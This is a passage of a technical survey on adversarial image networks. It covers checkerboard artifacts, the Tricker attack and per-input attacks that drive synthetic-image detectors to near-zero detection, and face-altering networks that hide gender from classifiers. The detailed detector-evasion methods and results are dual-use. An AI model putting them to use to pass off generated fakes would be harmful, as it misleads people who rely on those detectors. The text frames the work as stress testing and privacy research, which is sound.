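Two of the autoencoders, Base-Deconv and Conv-Deconv, also tend to leave a faint checkerboard pattern on their images. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) trace this common fault to the way deconvolution enlarges an image. Each value in the small input grid adds to a square window in the larger output grid, and neighbouring windows can overlap unevenly.

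In a single row, windows three positions wide that start every two positions overlap at every other position, so the positions alternately receive one contribution and two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, and some pixels receive four contributions while others receive one. If all weights and input values are equal, a flat grey area comes out as a regular grid of lighter and darker pixels. The overlap is even only when the spacing divides the window width.

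Base-Deconv and Conv-Deconv both enlarge the image with three such layers, whose windows are four, three and four positions wide, with a spacing of two, so the middle layer's windows overlap unevenly. The resulting pattern repeats every two positions, and the next layer doubles the grid, so the pattern should repeat about every four pixels in the finished picture. Both networks end with a layer whose window is four positions wide, with a spacing of one. Odena and colleagues note that such a layer can remove patterns whose period divides its width, including this one, but that some of the pattern often remains. A network can also learn weights that balance the uneven overlap, but this is difficult in practice, and even layers with uniform overlap often learn weights that produce a similar pattern.

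Resize-Conv avoids the problem by enlarging the grid with image resizing, then applying a convolution. Its pictures have no checkerboard but are very smooth. The smoothness may come partly from bilinear interpolation, the resizing method Baluja and Fischer used, which blends neighbouring values. Odena and colleagues had trouble with bilinear resizing and suggest it may suppress fine detail too strongly. They got their best results by repeating the nearest value. An autoencoder that used this method might have kept more of the texture and still avoided the checkerboard.

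The target classifier could be a second source of checkerboards. Computing gradients backwards through a convolutional layer is a deconvolution, so the gradients that train the autoencoder can contain the same pattern. Odena and colleagues saw this in generators trained against a discriminator whose first layer moved its filter two pixels at a time. They also speculate, without testing it, that such uneven gradients make classifiers easier to fool, since small changes to a few pixels with larger gradients would have an outsized effect. If so, some of the checkerboard in the autoencoders' pictures might help fool the classifier. The attack doesn't depend on it, though, because Resize-Conv fools the classifier about as often as Conv-Deconv.

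### Does unavoidable error make room for the attack?

In the dog photograph, many of the networks barely change the sky but make substantial changes around the edges of the face. Baluja and Fischer attribute this to the error their autoencoders can't avoid at edges. But the same change adds as much squared error there as in the sky, unless it is related to the existing error.

The general formula, with $e$ for the existing error and $d$ for the change that the attack adds, is

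$$\mathbb{E}[(e+d)^2] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[ed] + \mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

The middle term reduces the error added by the attack only if it is negative, which means that the change tends to cancel some of the existing error. An autoencoder that has reached the lowest squared error its layers allow can't make such a change. If it could, adding a little of that change would have improved the reconstruction, and training would already have added it. A network that has trained for only 6,400 steps probably hasn't reached that point, so a small reduction is possible, but it would shrink with further training.

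The explanation therefore needs the further assumption that the classifier is more sensitive to changes in detailed regions than in smooth ones. This is reasonable, since a classifier has to rely on texture and outlines to tell dogs from volcanoes. But if it is true, the attack would concentrate its changes in detailed regions even if the autoencoder reconstructed every edge perfectly, so the unavoidable error is not the cause.

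The original argument could hold with a different reconstruction loss. Suppose blur leaves half the pixels ten brightness steps too light and half ten too dark, and the loss adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. If the attack brightens each pixel by two steps, the errors become 12 and 8. They still average 10, so the loss doesn't change, whereas in a perfectly reconstructed sky it would rise by 2 per pixel. However, Baluja and Fischer used the $L_2$ distance, which doesn't have this property.

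Baluja and Fischer's maps of the difference between each original and its altered version can't show whether the attack is concentrated where the autoencoder makes errors or where the classifier is most sensitive. An autoencoder that blurs edges will produce a map with bright edges even if it attacks nothing. Subtracting the output of a plain autoencoder with the same layers would remove most of the blur and leave something closer to the attack. One could then compare the result with a map of the plain autoencoder's errors and a map of the classifier's sensitivity. Those two maps would overlap a good deal, since both would be strong around edges, but they should differ in enough places to tell which one the attack matches more closely.

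### The claim of diversity

Baluja and Fischer present the variety of their adversarial photographs as a main advantage of the method. They write that earlier attacks mostly add similar-looking noise, while theirs darken lines, add speckles or redraw textures. They suggest that this variety would make the attacks harder to detect and more useful for training stronger classifiers.

Their evidence is a page of pictures. They drew the photographs at random from the successful attacks, which is better than choosing the most striking ones, but they chose which details to enlarge. Some of the variety comes from mixing four target classes and several architectures on the page, so an attacker who trains one network for one target would get less variety.

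The perturbation-only networks are also an exception, since each does nearly the same thing to every photograph. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* nevertheless repeats the claim for adversarial transformation networks in general and attributes the diversity to the expressiveness of neural networks. Conv-FC is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because it has by far the most parameters of the four architectures and yet converged on a single ghostly soccer ball.

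In one sense, even the autoencoders lack diversity, because a trained network has no random input and so returns exactly one altered version of a given photograph. An attacker who wants ten different versions of a shuttle photograph that the classifier labels as a zebra needs ten networks, but could instead run an optimiser on that one image from ten random starting points.

In their 2017 abstract, Baluja and Fischer claim "exceptional diversity of output". In the abstract of *Learning to Attack*, the 2018 conference version, they again name Inception ResNet v2 as the target for photographs, but they no longer mention diversity and instead emphasise the weaknesses the attacks reveal in the target network.

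A simple way to measure diversity is to subtract each original from its altered version and calculate how similar the differences are across photographs. Conv-FC should score very low on diversity. But an autoencoder would score high even without the fooling loss, because its blur follows the edges of each photograph, and no two photographs have the same edges. A more practical test is to train a detector on the output of some networks and see whether it recognises the output of others. Baluja and Fischer expected detectors to have difficulty with their attacks but didn't test this. The checkerboards make that expectation doubtful for two of the three autoencoders, since a detector can easily learn a grid that repeats every few pixels.

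## Later benchmarks against attacks computed image by image

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, by Awad, Elhady and colleagues, compares a network called Tricker with per-input attacks, a comparison missing from Baluja and Fischer's test on photographs. Tricker targets a different kind of classifier, detectors that label an image as either real or the output of an image generator. It takes a generated image and returns a rebuilt copy that the detector should label real. The paper presents this work as a stress test, because a detector that catches only unaltered fakes gives its users a false sense of security.

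Researchers had fooled detectors of generated images before. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) reduced one forensic classifier's accuracy to nearly 0%. *SpoC* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to add the traces of a real camera to generated images, and the altered images fooled detectors that were not used in training.

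Tricker's direct forerunner is *Adversarial Reality* (2025), in which Ciftci, Solar and colleagues trained a conventional U-Net for the same task. Awad and colleagues give its average success rate as close to 82% when the attacker has full access to the detector. They found too little detail in the publication to reproduce the method, so they don't use it as a baseline. They also point out that it covered mostly convolutional detectors, which is a narrow basis for claims about detectors in general.

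### Tricker's design and loss

Tricker is a U-Net-style autoencoder with about 8 million parameters. It halves the resolution of a 256-by-256-pixel image three times and then scales it back up, with skip connections from the early layers to the late ones. Attention layers let distant parts of the image influence each other. The network outputs every pixel itself, and no later step adds the original image or clips the change. Tricker is therefore an adversarial autoencoder, though its skip connections make copying the input easier.

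The loss has the same two parts as Baluja and Fischer's. The fooling loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the answer "certainly real" and the detector's output. With a one-hot target it reduces to a logarithm, so the whole loss for an image $x$ and its rebuilt copy $x'$ is

$$-2 \ln p_{\mathrm{real}}(x') + 5\,\mathrm{RMSE}(x, x').$$

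RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the two images, with pixels between 0 and 1. There is no reranking because a two-class detector has no order of other classes to preserve. The logarithm also helps early in training, because its slope with respect to the detector's raw score is steepest when the detector is certain that the image is fake, where a squared loss on probabilities is almost flat.

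The weight of 5 is a weak penalty, even though it is much larger than the 0.01 used in 2017. An RMSE of one brightness step (out of 255) adds only 0.02 to the loss. Raising the probability of "real" from 0.50 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 1.37, so it reduces the total loss even if it adds almost 70 steps of RMSE, and it rarely requires nearly that many.

Awad and colleagues varied this weight, beta, for one detector and one generator. With small values, the success rate reached nearly 99% by the third pass through the training images. With larger values, it levelled off at about 82%. This may be because RMSE is an unsquared distance, so a large enough weight makes exact copying the best choice for images that are hard to change. Fidelity kept improving after the attack stopped getting stronger, so they trained until the total loss stopped falling.

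At a small beta, a plain convolutional U-Net, a version with residual blocks, and the full design with attention all reached nearly 100% attack success by the third epoch. The full design preserved the images best, the residual version came close, and the plain one was clearly worse even after more training.

### Four detectors and five generators

| Detector | What it examines | Fakes detected before any attack |
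|---|---|---|
| D³ | CLIP features of the image and of a copy with its patches shuffled | 87.6% |
| GramNet | Texture statistics from a convolutional network | 93.5% |
| RINE | Features from the intermediate layers of CLIP | 96.0% |
| SPAI | The image's frequency spectrum | 84.3% |

D³ and RINE both use the image encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Awad and colleagues left out several other detectors that already missed many fakes, because a further drop in detection would have been weak evidence that the attack worked.

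The fakes came from five generators of different types: BigGAN, VQDM, VAR and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Each generator supplied 4,000 images for training and 2,000 for evaluation. The researchers trained a separate Tricker for every pair of detector and generator, 20 in all. Most tests of transfer vary only the model under attack, but this one also varied the generator.

### MIG and MuMoDIG

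The two main comparators are per-input attacks that try to transfer well. MIG, short for momentum integrated gradients, uses a technique for explaining a network's answer. Integrated gradients start from a baseline image $b$, usually plain black, and fade it gradually into the image $x$. At each point along the way the method computes the gradient of the network's output $f$, and it multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

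$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + u(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,du .$$

MIG mainly uses the sign of this number, to decide whether to brighten or darken pixel $i$, whereas an explanation uses its size to show how much the pixel contributed to the answer. Averaging over the whole fade gives a steadier direction than the gradient at a single point, since that gradient may reflect a quirk of the surrogate. MIG then adds a momentum term, which carries over the directions from earlier steps. It moves the image a small step and repeats the process. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that the attack works best when the earlier directions keep their full weight.

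MuMoDIG averages over several fades instead of one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* that the attack is sensitive to the choice of baselines. If a baseline is brighter than the image at some pixel, then $x_i - b_i$ is negative and reverses the direction of the attack there. With six arbitrary baselines, the success rate fell from 100% to 18.6% even against the surrogate itself. MuMoDIG therefore builds baselines that are nowhere brighter than the image, by dividing each colour channel's values into random ranges and replacing every value with the lowest in its range. It also resizes or distorts the image at random to make the gradients more varied.

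Both attacks require a lot of computation. Ten steps with six points along a single fade take 60 forward and backward passes through the target classifier, and using more fades multiplies that number.

### Detection under attack with full access

When the attacker had full access to the detector, all three attacks nearly eliminated detection. Before the attacks, the detectors caught 90.4% of the fakes. Afterwards, averaged over the 20 pairs, they caught 0.71% of the fakes altered by Tricker, 1.56% of those altered by MIG and 0.35% of those altered by MuMoDIG.

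The difference between Tricker and MIG comes from one pair, in which GramNet still detected 17.6% of the images from VAR after MIG's attack. That pair contributes more than half of MIG's average, which is 0.72% over the other 19 pairs. On this measure the three attacks are practically equal, and a trained network loses very little effectiveness by working in a single pass.

Awad and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative form of the fast gradient sign method. After the attack, an average of 2.9% of fakes were still detected, all of them by RINE, which gives that detector a rate of about 11.6%. MIG and MuMoDIG did better against RINE within the same budget, so the remaining detections were due to this run of PGD rather than to any robustness in RINE. A longer run might have closed the gap.

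All of these figures count an image as detected if the detector gives "real" a probability below 0.5. They don't show how often the detector wrongly flags real photographs, or whether a stricter threshold would catch more of the altered fakes. The researchers appear to have used the evaluation images to decide when to stop training, though not to update the weights. With detection rates this close to zero, that can't have made much difference.

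### Fidelity without matched distortion

Tricker has no hard limit on the change, while Awad and colleagues gave the other two attacks a budget of 16/255 per pixel. The RMSE, in brightness steps, varied a great deal with the detector:

| Detector attacked | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 6.80 | 9.91 | 9.82 |
| GramNet | 6.38 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| RINE | 3.61 | 10.22 | 9.89 |
| SPAI | 6.16 | 6.91 | 1.71 |
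| Average | 5.74 | 7.23 | 5.74 |
| Standard deviation | 1.44 | 3.86 | 4.75 |

On average Tricker ties with MuMoDIG, but it is far more consistent. The researchers also report SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Tricker averages 0.954 with a standard deviation of 0.013, against 0.829 for MIG and 0.867 for MuMoDIG. On LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network extracts from two images, Tricker averages 0.041 with a standard deviation of 0.016. MIG averages 0.188 and MuMoDIG 0.154, and their standard deviations are close to or larger than these averages. MuMoDIG does better than Tricker on PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better, with 36.4 decibels against 34.3.

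These averages don't show that Tricker needs less distortion. MIG and MuMoDIG only keep distortion within a fixed budget and don't minimize it, so they may have altered the images for D³ and RINE much more than necessary. The researchers could have lowered the budget until detection rose to Tricker's level, then compared the distortion.

The comparison is easier to interpret where the per-input attack changed the images less. On GramNet and SPAI, MuMoDIG's RMSE was about a quarter of Tricker's, and its overall average of 0.35% means that neither detector could have caught more than 1.4% of the fakes. MuMoDIG is therefore the better attack on those two detectors by RMSE, but it's unclear which is better on D³ and RINE.

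RMSE can also hide a conspicuous local flaw. If a network changes 1% of the pixels by 57 steps and leaves the rest unchanged, the RMSE is about 5.7, the same as Tricker's average. Awad and colleagues found ring-like patterns, overly bright patches and a small dark mark below a dog's nose in Tricker's worst examples. MIG and MuMoDIG instead spread noise over the whole picture. The LPIPS scores suggest that viewers might well prefer Tricker's images, but the researchers didn't ask viewers to compare them.

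### How many images repay the training

A trained network has to recover its training cost through the time it saves on each image. Awad and colleagues calculate the number of images at which it does so by dividing the training time by the time saved per image. For D³, an epoch took 292 seconds and training lasted 32.8 epochs on average. MIG then needed 15.78 seconds per image and Tricker 0.0132:

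$$\frac{292 \times 32.8}{15.78 - 0.0132} = \frac{9{,}578}{15.77} \approx 607.5,$$

so Tricker is ahead from the 608th image onwards. By then MIG would have been running for 2 hours and 40 minutes.

| Detector | Training time | MIG, per image | Images to repay training | MuMoDIG, per image | Images to repay training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 | 5.55 s | 1,730 |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 0.49 s | 5,954 |
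| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 2.16 s | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 2.35 s | 4,998 |

Tricker takes 13 milliseconds regardless of the detector. The per-input attacks run the detector many times, so they are slow against large detectors and fast against GramNet.

Whether a Tricker saves time in evaluating a detector depends on the number of test images. With 2,000 images per pair, as in this study, training a Tricker is faster than running MIG for every detector except GramNet, but faster than running MuMoDIG only for D³. This comparison excludes the runs needed to choose beta, and the attacker also needs a few thousand training images before starting.

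The timings probably also depend on the software. MIG takes nearly three times as long as MuMoDIG on D³ but less time on GramNet. If each attack's time were the number of gradients multiplied by the time needed to compute one, the ratio between the two attacks would be the same for every detector. A more efficient implementation of MIG could therefore raise the figure of 608.

Tricker is up to 1,195 times faster than MIG, but the attacks it was compared with are unusually slow. *PAR-AdvGAN* compares a trained generator with seven per-input attacks on image classifiers. The fastest of these is the single-step fast gradient sign method, and the generator was faster by a factor of 1.9, 2.5 or 4.4, depending on the classifier.

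Trained attacks suit detectors because the attack has to produce only one wrong label. With 1,000 classes, the training required can become impractical. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes that one established method trains a separate generator for each target class and source model. Testing random target classes with four source models would take 4,000 generators, so the paper's comparison covers only ten target classes.

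### Transfer to other generators and detectors

Because a trained network may depend on the kind of images it has seen, Awad and colleagues tested each Tricker on fakes from generators missing from its training. Detection still fell sharply in most cases. The clearest exception was D³, which caught 42.6% of BigGAN images when Tricker had trained on the other generators. VQDM was the best source of training images overall. Against GramNet, a Tricker trained on VQDM images distorted the fakes less than one trained on the generator under test, with a PSNR of 36.0 decibels instead of 33.2.

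Changing the detector weakens the attack much more. With the generator unchanged, detectors that Tricker hadn't trained against still caught 68.0% of its fakes, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. Baluja and Fischer's digits also transferred poorly to other classifiers.

The averages don't show that an attack can transfer well from one detector to another but poorly in the other direction. When Tricker trained against RINE, GramNet caught only 6.2% of the altered fakes, even from generators that were new to Tricker. When Tricker trained against GramNet, RINE caught 96.4%, as many as with no attack. A Tricker trained against SPAI had almost no effect on GramNet, which still caught 97.9% of its images after enlargement, so rebuilding an image is not enough by itself to fool GramNet.

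D³ and RINE share an image encoder, which should help attacks transfer between them. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) proposes an attack that requires knowing only the pre-trained encoder inside a detector, not the layers on top. MIG and MuMoDIG transferred well in both directions. Tricker transferred less evenly. Training it against D³ cut detection by RINE to 16.8%, but training it against RINE cut detection by D³ only to 47.8%. A network that trains for dozens of epochs against one detector may come to rely on that detector's final layers, much as training with a smaller $\beta$ seemed to tie the digit networks to their training classifiers.

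Attacks can transfer between detectors that share a principle, just as they can between those that share an encoder. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors that pass an image through an autoencoder and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that the image is fake. The attack makes a nearly invisible change that increases the error, and the altered images transferred across the detectors.

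MIG's better transfer may be partly due to its larger changes to the images. It transferred well from D³ and RINE, where its RMSE was about 10, and poorly from GramNet, where its RMSE was below 2. GramNet's architecture also differs most from those of the other detectors, so this isn't conclusive. A test at equal distortion would be needed here too.

Of the two per-input attacks, Ren and colleagues found MuMoDIG much stronger than MIG on ordinary image classifiers, with average transfer success of 73.9% against 50.8% from the same surrogate. MIG transferred better on the detectors, however, which is another reason not to assume that results carry over from one task to another.

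### Compression, blurring and resizing

Online platforms often compress or resize images, which can weaken an attack or the detector. Awad and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 75, blurring, and resizing to half or double the original size. The table gives the percentage of fakes detected. "Same" means the attacker had access to the detector being tested, and "other" means the attack had to transfer.

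| Attack | No processing | JPEG | Blur | Half size | Double size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 55.1 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Tricker, same | 0.7 | 32.2 | 59.2 | 24.7 | 13.9 |
| MIG, same | 1.6 | 0.5 | 25.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| MuMoDIG, same | 0.4 | 2.8 | 37.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Tricker, other | 68.0 | 54.8 | 81.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| MIG, other | 45.8 | 46.4 | 77.8 | 49.5 | 45.0 |
| MuMoDIG, other | 51.1 | 45.8 | 80.2 | 55.9 | 53.9 |

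After compression, the detectors caught 32% of Tricker's images but only 0.5% of MIG's. Tricker's changes are evidently more fragile, although the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. Tricker's figure of 0.7% for unprocessed images covers only the generator it trained on, while the figures for processed images average over all five generators, four of which were new to each network. Detection of Tricker's images rose to 13.9% when they were doubled in size. Doubling barely affects the detectors or the other two attacks, so much of that rise probably comes from the unfamiliar generators. Compression would then account for about 18 points, still far more than MIG lost.

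In the transfer tests, JPEG compression without any attack lowers detection to 55.1%. Tricker lowers it by only another 0.3 points, to 54.8%, while MIG lowers it by almost 9. Awad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that compression improves Tricker's evasion, because detection of its images falls from 68.0% to 54.8% when they are compressed.

GramNet distorts these averages. JPEG compression alone reduces its detection rate from 93.5% to 0.5%, as the researchers point out in their appendix, so an attack has almost no detections left to prevent. But the results don't support the claim even when GramNet is excluded as a target, because the other three detectors catch 73.3% of compressed fakes without an attack and 72.8% with a transferred Tricker attack.

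The near-zero average combines real effects in opposite directions. After compression, a Tricker trained against D³ lowers RINE's detection from 72.9% to 53.8%, while one trained against GramNet raises SPAI's from 83.8% to 90.5%. Someone testing a detector therefore needs the result for each pair of training and test detectors, and a control with the same processing but no attack.

Blur raises GramNet's detection rate on fakes to 98.7% and SPAI's to 92.7%. The detectors may have become better at recognising fakes, or they may have started to call most blurred images fake, including real photographs. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test on blurred real photographs, so the detection rate on fakes isn't sufficient as the only measure.

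### Other comparisons between trained and per-input attacks

Evidence about transfer between image classifiers is mixed. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) tests the whole-image generator of Naseer and colleagues. Under this attack, ten classifiers had an average accuracy of 70.0%, ranging from 31.5% to 90.6%. A per-input attack that combined several known improvements did significantly better than this and the other trained generators in the test.

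*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. Per-input attacks with an extra fine-tuning stage transferred about as well as two generator methods, or better. The generators also lost much more transferability when the perturbation budget shrank. According to the paper, they depend on drawing recognisable features of the target class, which takes visible changes. Conv-FC's faint soccer ball is one such feature.

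*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the opposite result for untargeted attacks, with its generator transferring better than iterative methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In each of these three papers, the best attack is the one the paper introduces, so the choice and tuning of the baselines could have affected the outcome. When Wang and colleagues tested attacks under the same settings, some newer ones failed to beat established baselines. But they mostly compare attacks within each category, so their results don't settle whether trained generators work better than per-input attacks.

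Their results show why success with full access is a poor guide to transfer. Against the surrogate, the iterative fast gradient sign method succeeded on 99.6% of images and the single-step version on 49.2%. Against a different convolutional classifier, the iterative version succeeded on 36.5% and the single-step version on 54.6%. An attack can fit one model too closely, so Tricker could also transfer poorly despite its near-perfect results against its own detectors.

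An attacker can also produce a whole new image without training a network for the purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a public challenge that ranked attacks by how well they evaded detectors and preserved the image. The winning team used latent diffusion inversion, which finds a compressed code that an image generator can turn back into the picture. The attacker can then alter the code instead of the pixels. The organisers conclude that attacks on such codes outperform attacks on pixels, but the winner's 2,740 points were only about 1% more than the 2,709 scored by the second-placed team, which combined gradients from several detectors.

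## Protective uses: face privacy and training stronger classifiers

A network that rebuilds images to fool a classifier can also protect people in photographs from a classifier that extracts private information about them. The owner of a classifier can also train it on images that fool it, in the hope of making it harder to fool.

### Hiding gender but not identity

Biometric databases store photographs so that software can recognise people, but the photographs also reveal age, gender and race, which those people may not have agreed to share. Disguising the faces completely would hide these attributes but make the database useless for recognition. In *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional autoencoder to alter a face so that a gender classifier gets the gender wrong but a face matcher, which scores how similar two faces are, still recognises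 the person. The network is semi-adversarial because it works against only one of the two programs.

The goal has three parts:

$$J = \lambda_D J_D(X, X') + \lambda_G J_G(y, X') + \lambda_M J_M(X, X').$$

$X$ is the original photograph, $X'$ is the altered one, $y$ is the person's gender label, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. $J_D$ is a reconstruction loss and $J_G$ is a fooling loss, as in Baluja and Fischer's objective. The matcher represents each face as a list of 2,622 numbers, and the new third term, $J_M$, is the squared distance between the lists for the original and altered faces.

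Training has two stages. The first uses only $J_D$, to teach the autoencoder to reproduce faces. The second uses only $J_G$ and $J_M$, with equal weights that the researchers didn't tune. No term compares pixels in the second stage, so the network can make any change that doesn't alter the matcher's description.

Two frozen neural networks guide the training. The auxiliary gender classifier correctly classified 96.14% of test faces, and the auxiliary matcher is VGG-Face, a publicly available network. Mirjalili and colleagues discard both after training and evaluate the autoencoder with other software.

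### Gender prototypes

The autoencoder can produce three versions of each face, depending on which gender prototype, or average face, it receives. The male prototype is the average of 65,160 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the female prototype is the average of 92,190.

The encoder takes the greyscale photograph and the prototype of the person's own gender. It reduces them to 37,632 numbers, about three quarters of the photograph's pixel count of 50,176, and the decoder expands these into 128 image-sized maps. The network then adds a second prototype, which can be of the same gender, the opposite gender or a neutral mixture, and a final convolutional layer combines it with the maps into a picture. Anyone running the network has to know each person's gender, whereas Baluja and Fischer's networks need no labels.

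The fooling loss uses two of the three versions:

$$J_G = S\big(y, f_G(X'_{\mathrm{same}})\big) + S\big(1-y, f_G(X'_{\mathrm{opp}})\big),$$

where $f_G$ is the gender classifier and $S$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the desired answer. The classifier should thus get the same-gender version right and the opposite-gender version wrong. Mirjalili and colleagues found that without this pairing the changes overfitted the auxiliary classifier. The matcher term covers only the same-gender version.

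The architecture has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. Let $h$ stand for the decoder's maps, $P$ for the second prototype, and $K$ and $Q$ for the last layer's filters on each. The picture is

$$X' = \mathrm{sigmoid}(K * h + Q * P + b),$$

where $*$ is convolution, $b$ is a constant and the sigmoid squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. The maps $h$ are the same for all three versions. Before the sigmoid, the opposite-gender version therefore differs from the same-gender version by exactly $Q * (P_{\mathrm{opp}} - P_{\mathrm{same}})$. This is one fixed pattern for all men and its negative for all women. The network rebuilds the whole image, but the step that switches the gender works much like the single pattern that Baluja and Fischer's perturbation-only networks added to every photograph.

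### Gender errors and match rates

The evaluation tested two gender classifiers that were not used in training, a research program called IntraFace and an unnamed commercial product. The table gives their error rates on the original photographs and on the opposite-gender versions.

| Dataset | IntraFace, original | IntraFace, altered | Commercial, original | Commercial, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
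| CelebA (test part) | 19.7% | 39.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| MUCT | 8.0% | 39.2% | 5.1% | 25.4% |
| LFW | 33.4% | 72.5% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| AR-face | 16.9% | 53.8% | 9.3% | 26.9% |

Errors rise in every case, but the commercial classifier still identifies gender correctly in 73% to 86% of the altered faces. Someone who wants to profile people by gender could still do so, though less accurately.

A higher error rate doesn't always mean more privacy, because gender has only two labels here. IntraFace is wrong on 72.5% of the altered LFW faces, so reversing its answers gives the correct gender for 72.5% of them, compared with the 66.6% it gets right on the original photographs. About 78% of LFW images show men, so always answering "male" is more accurate than either. Good protection would leave the classifier's answer unrelated to the person's gender, and a single error rate can't establish that.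 ROC curves, which plot a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold, are more informative. Mirjalili and colleagues report that IntraFace's curve on altered AR-face images is close to that of random guessing.

For the matcher, they report the true match rate, the share of pairs of the same person that it accepts. They set the threshold so that it also accepts 1% of pairs of different people. The matcher is again a commercial product that they did not use to train the autoencoder.

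| Version of the face | MUCT | LFW | AR-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.88% | 90.29% | 94.97% |
| Same-gender | 99.79% | 90.02% | 94.11% |
| Neutral | 99.57% | 88.47% | 91.95% |
| Opposite-gender | 98.44% | 83.45% | 90.81% |

The paper describes these rates as very close to the originals. That is fair for the same-gender versions, but those versions don't hide gender. For the opposite-gender versions on LFW, the share of genuine pairs that the matcher rejects rises from 9.7% to 16.6%. On MUCT it rises from 0.12% to 1.56%, which is still low but thirteen times as high. The matcher term didn't cover the opposite-gender versions in training, and extending it to them would be an obvious thing to try.

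An earlier method by Othman and Ross, which mixes each face with another, raised the commercial gender classifier's error to between 41% and 54%, but it damaged matching so badly that the faces were of little use for recognition. The autoencoder gives up much of that gender protection to keep the matcher working.

### Five networks instead of one

Two unseen classifiers are a small sample, and Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018), in *Gender Privacy*, called generalisation to many unseen classifiers an open problem. They also pointed out that a person may still recognise the gender in the altered pictures, so in principle some classifier can too.

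Their remedy was to train five semi-adversarial networks, each against its own auxiliary gender classifier, so that at least one of the five altered faces would fool any given classifier. This works only if the five auxiliary classifiers make different mistakes. The researchers tried three ways of varying them: different random starting weights, extra copies of the photographs of some randomly chosen people, and extra copies of some photographs of Black people, whom CelebA underrepresents. On MORPH, a collection in which 77% of the images show Black people, the third method produced the most accurate auxiliary classifiers, with an average error of 5.55%, against 6.33% and 6.34% for the other two. Its classifiers were also the most varied, by a small margin. The new networks used eight prototypes, one for each combination of gender, two age groups and two races, because a prototype averaged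 over all men or all women could also shift a person's apparent age or race.

The test covered nine unseen gender classifiers. One was the same as another of the nine, except that it averaged its answers over seven relit copies of each picture. Results varied widely between the five networks, and some altered faces were easier to classify than the originals. Still, every classifier did worse on faces altered by at least one of the five networks.

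The most favourable curves in the paper come from choosing, for each face, whichever of the five versions most misled the classifier being tested. This choice requires the true gender and the classifier's outputs, so a database owner couldn't make it for an unknown classifier. Choosing the best of five also improves the results automatically. If each version fooled a classifier 20% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the five would succeed 67% of the time.

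Mirjalili and colleagues therefore also tested a realistic procedure that picks one of the five versions at random. In most cases it confused unseen classifiers more than the single network from 2017 did. The random choice also means that a snooper who reverses the classifier's answer can't count on being right. Two of four unseen face matchers performed almost as well as on the original images, and the other two performed slightly worse.

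Keeping faces recognisable gives a snooper another way to infer gender. If the matcher can link ten altered photographs of one person, the snooper can combine the ten gender predictions. If it can link an altered photograph to an unaltered one, the snooper can read the gender from the unaltered one. No change to the gender signal within a single photograph prevents either attack.

### Classifiers retrained on altered faces

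None of the nine classifiers, including those the researchers built themselves, had trained on altered faces. An attacker who obtains the network that alters the faces can run labelled faces through it and train a new classifier on the output.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, describe this situation as a game in which one player moves first. The defender publishes a way of altering data, $z$, with parameters $u$. The snooper then trains a classifier with parameters $v$ to recover the private label $y$. The best defence solves

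$$\min_u \max_v \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{loss}(z(x;u), y; v)\big],$$

where the expression being maximised is high when the snooper's classifier is accurate. A semi-adversarial network doesn't solve this problem, because its auxiliary classifier stays frozen. It defends against one $v$, or five in the ensemble, and the snooper is free to choose another.

Semi-adversarial networks may be especially vulnerable to classifiers retrained on the altered images. They choose the prototype based on the person's true gender, so every altered woman's face carries one pattern and every altered man's face carries its negative. A new classifier could learn to infer gender from the pattern, unless the pattern happens to cancel the gender cues in the original faces, which one fixed pattern is unlikely to do for everyone.

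Recent studies of attackers who train classifiers to infer private attributes mostly concern face templates, the lists of numbers that recognition systems store in place of photographs. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) reports that template protection, compression and added noise all leave substantial information about gender, age and ethnicity. Only encrypting the templates reduced prediction to chance. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) regenerated faces from templates that privacy-preserving systems had protected, and these attributes were still visible. It also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the attributes directly from the templates. Neither study tests altered photographs, so both are only indirect evidence about semi-adversarial networks. They suggest that attributes tend to survive as long as the data remains good enough for matching and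 the attacker can read it.

Work on hiding identity raises similar doubts. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that small adversarial changes can't reliably protect faces in photographs. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) takes on the snooper who trains on protected pictures. The standard method in that field chooses small changes $\delta_i$ that make training *easier*:

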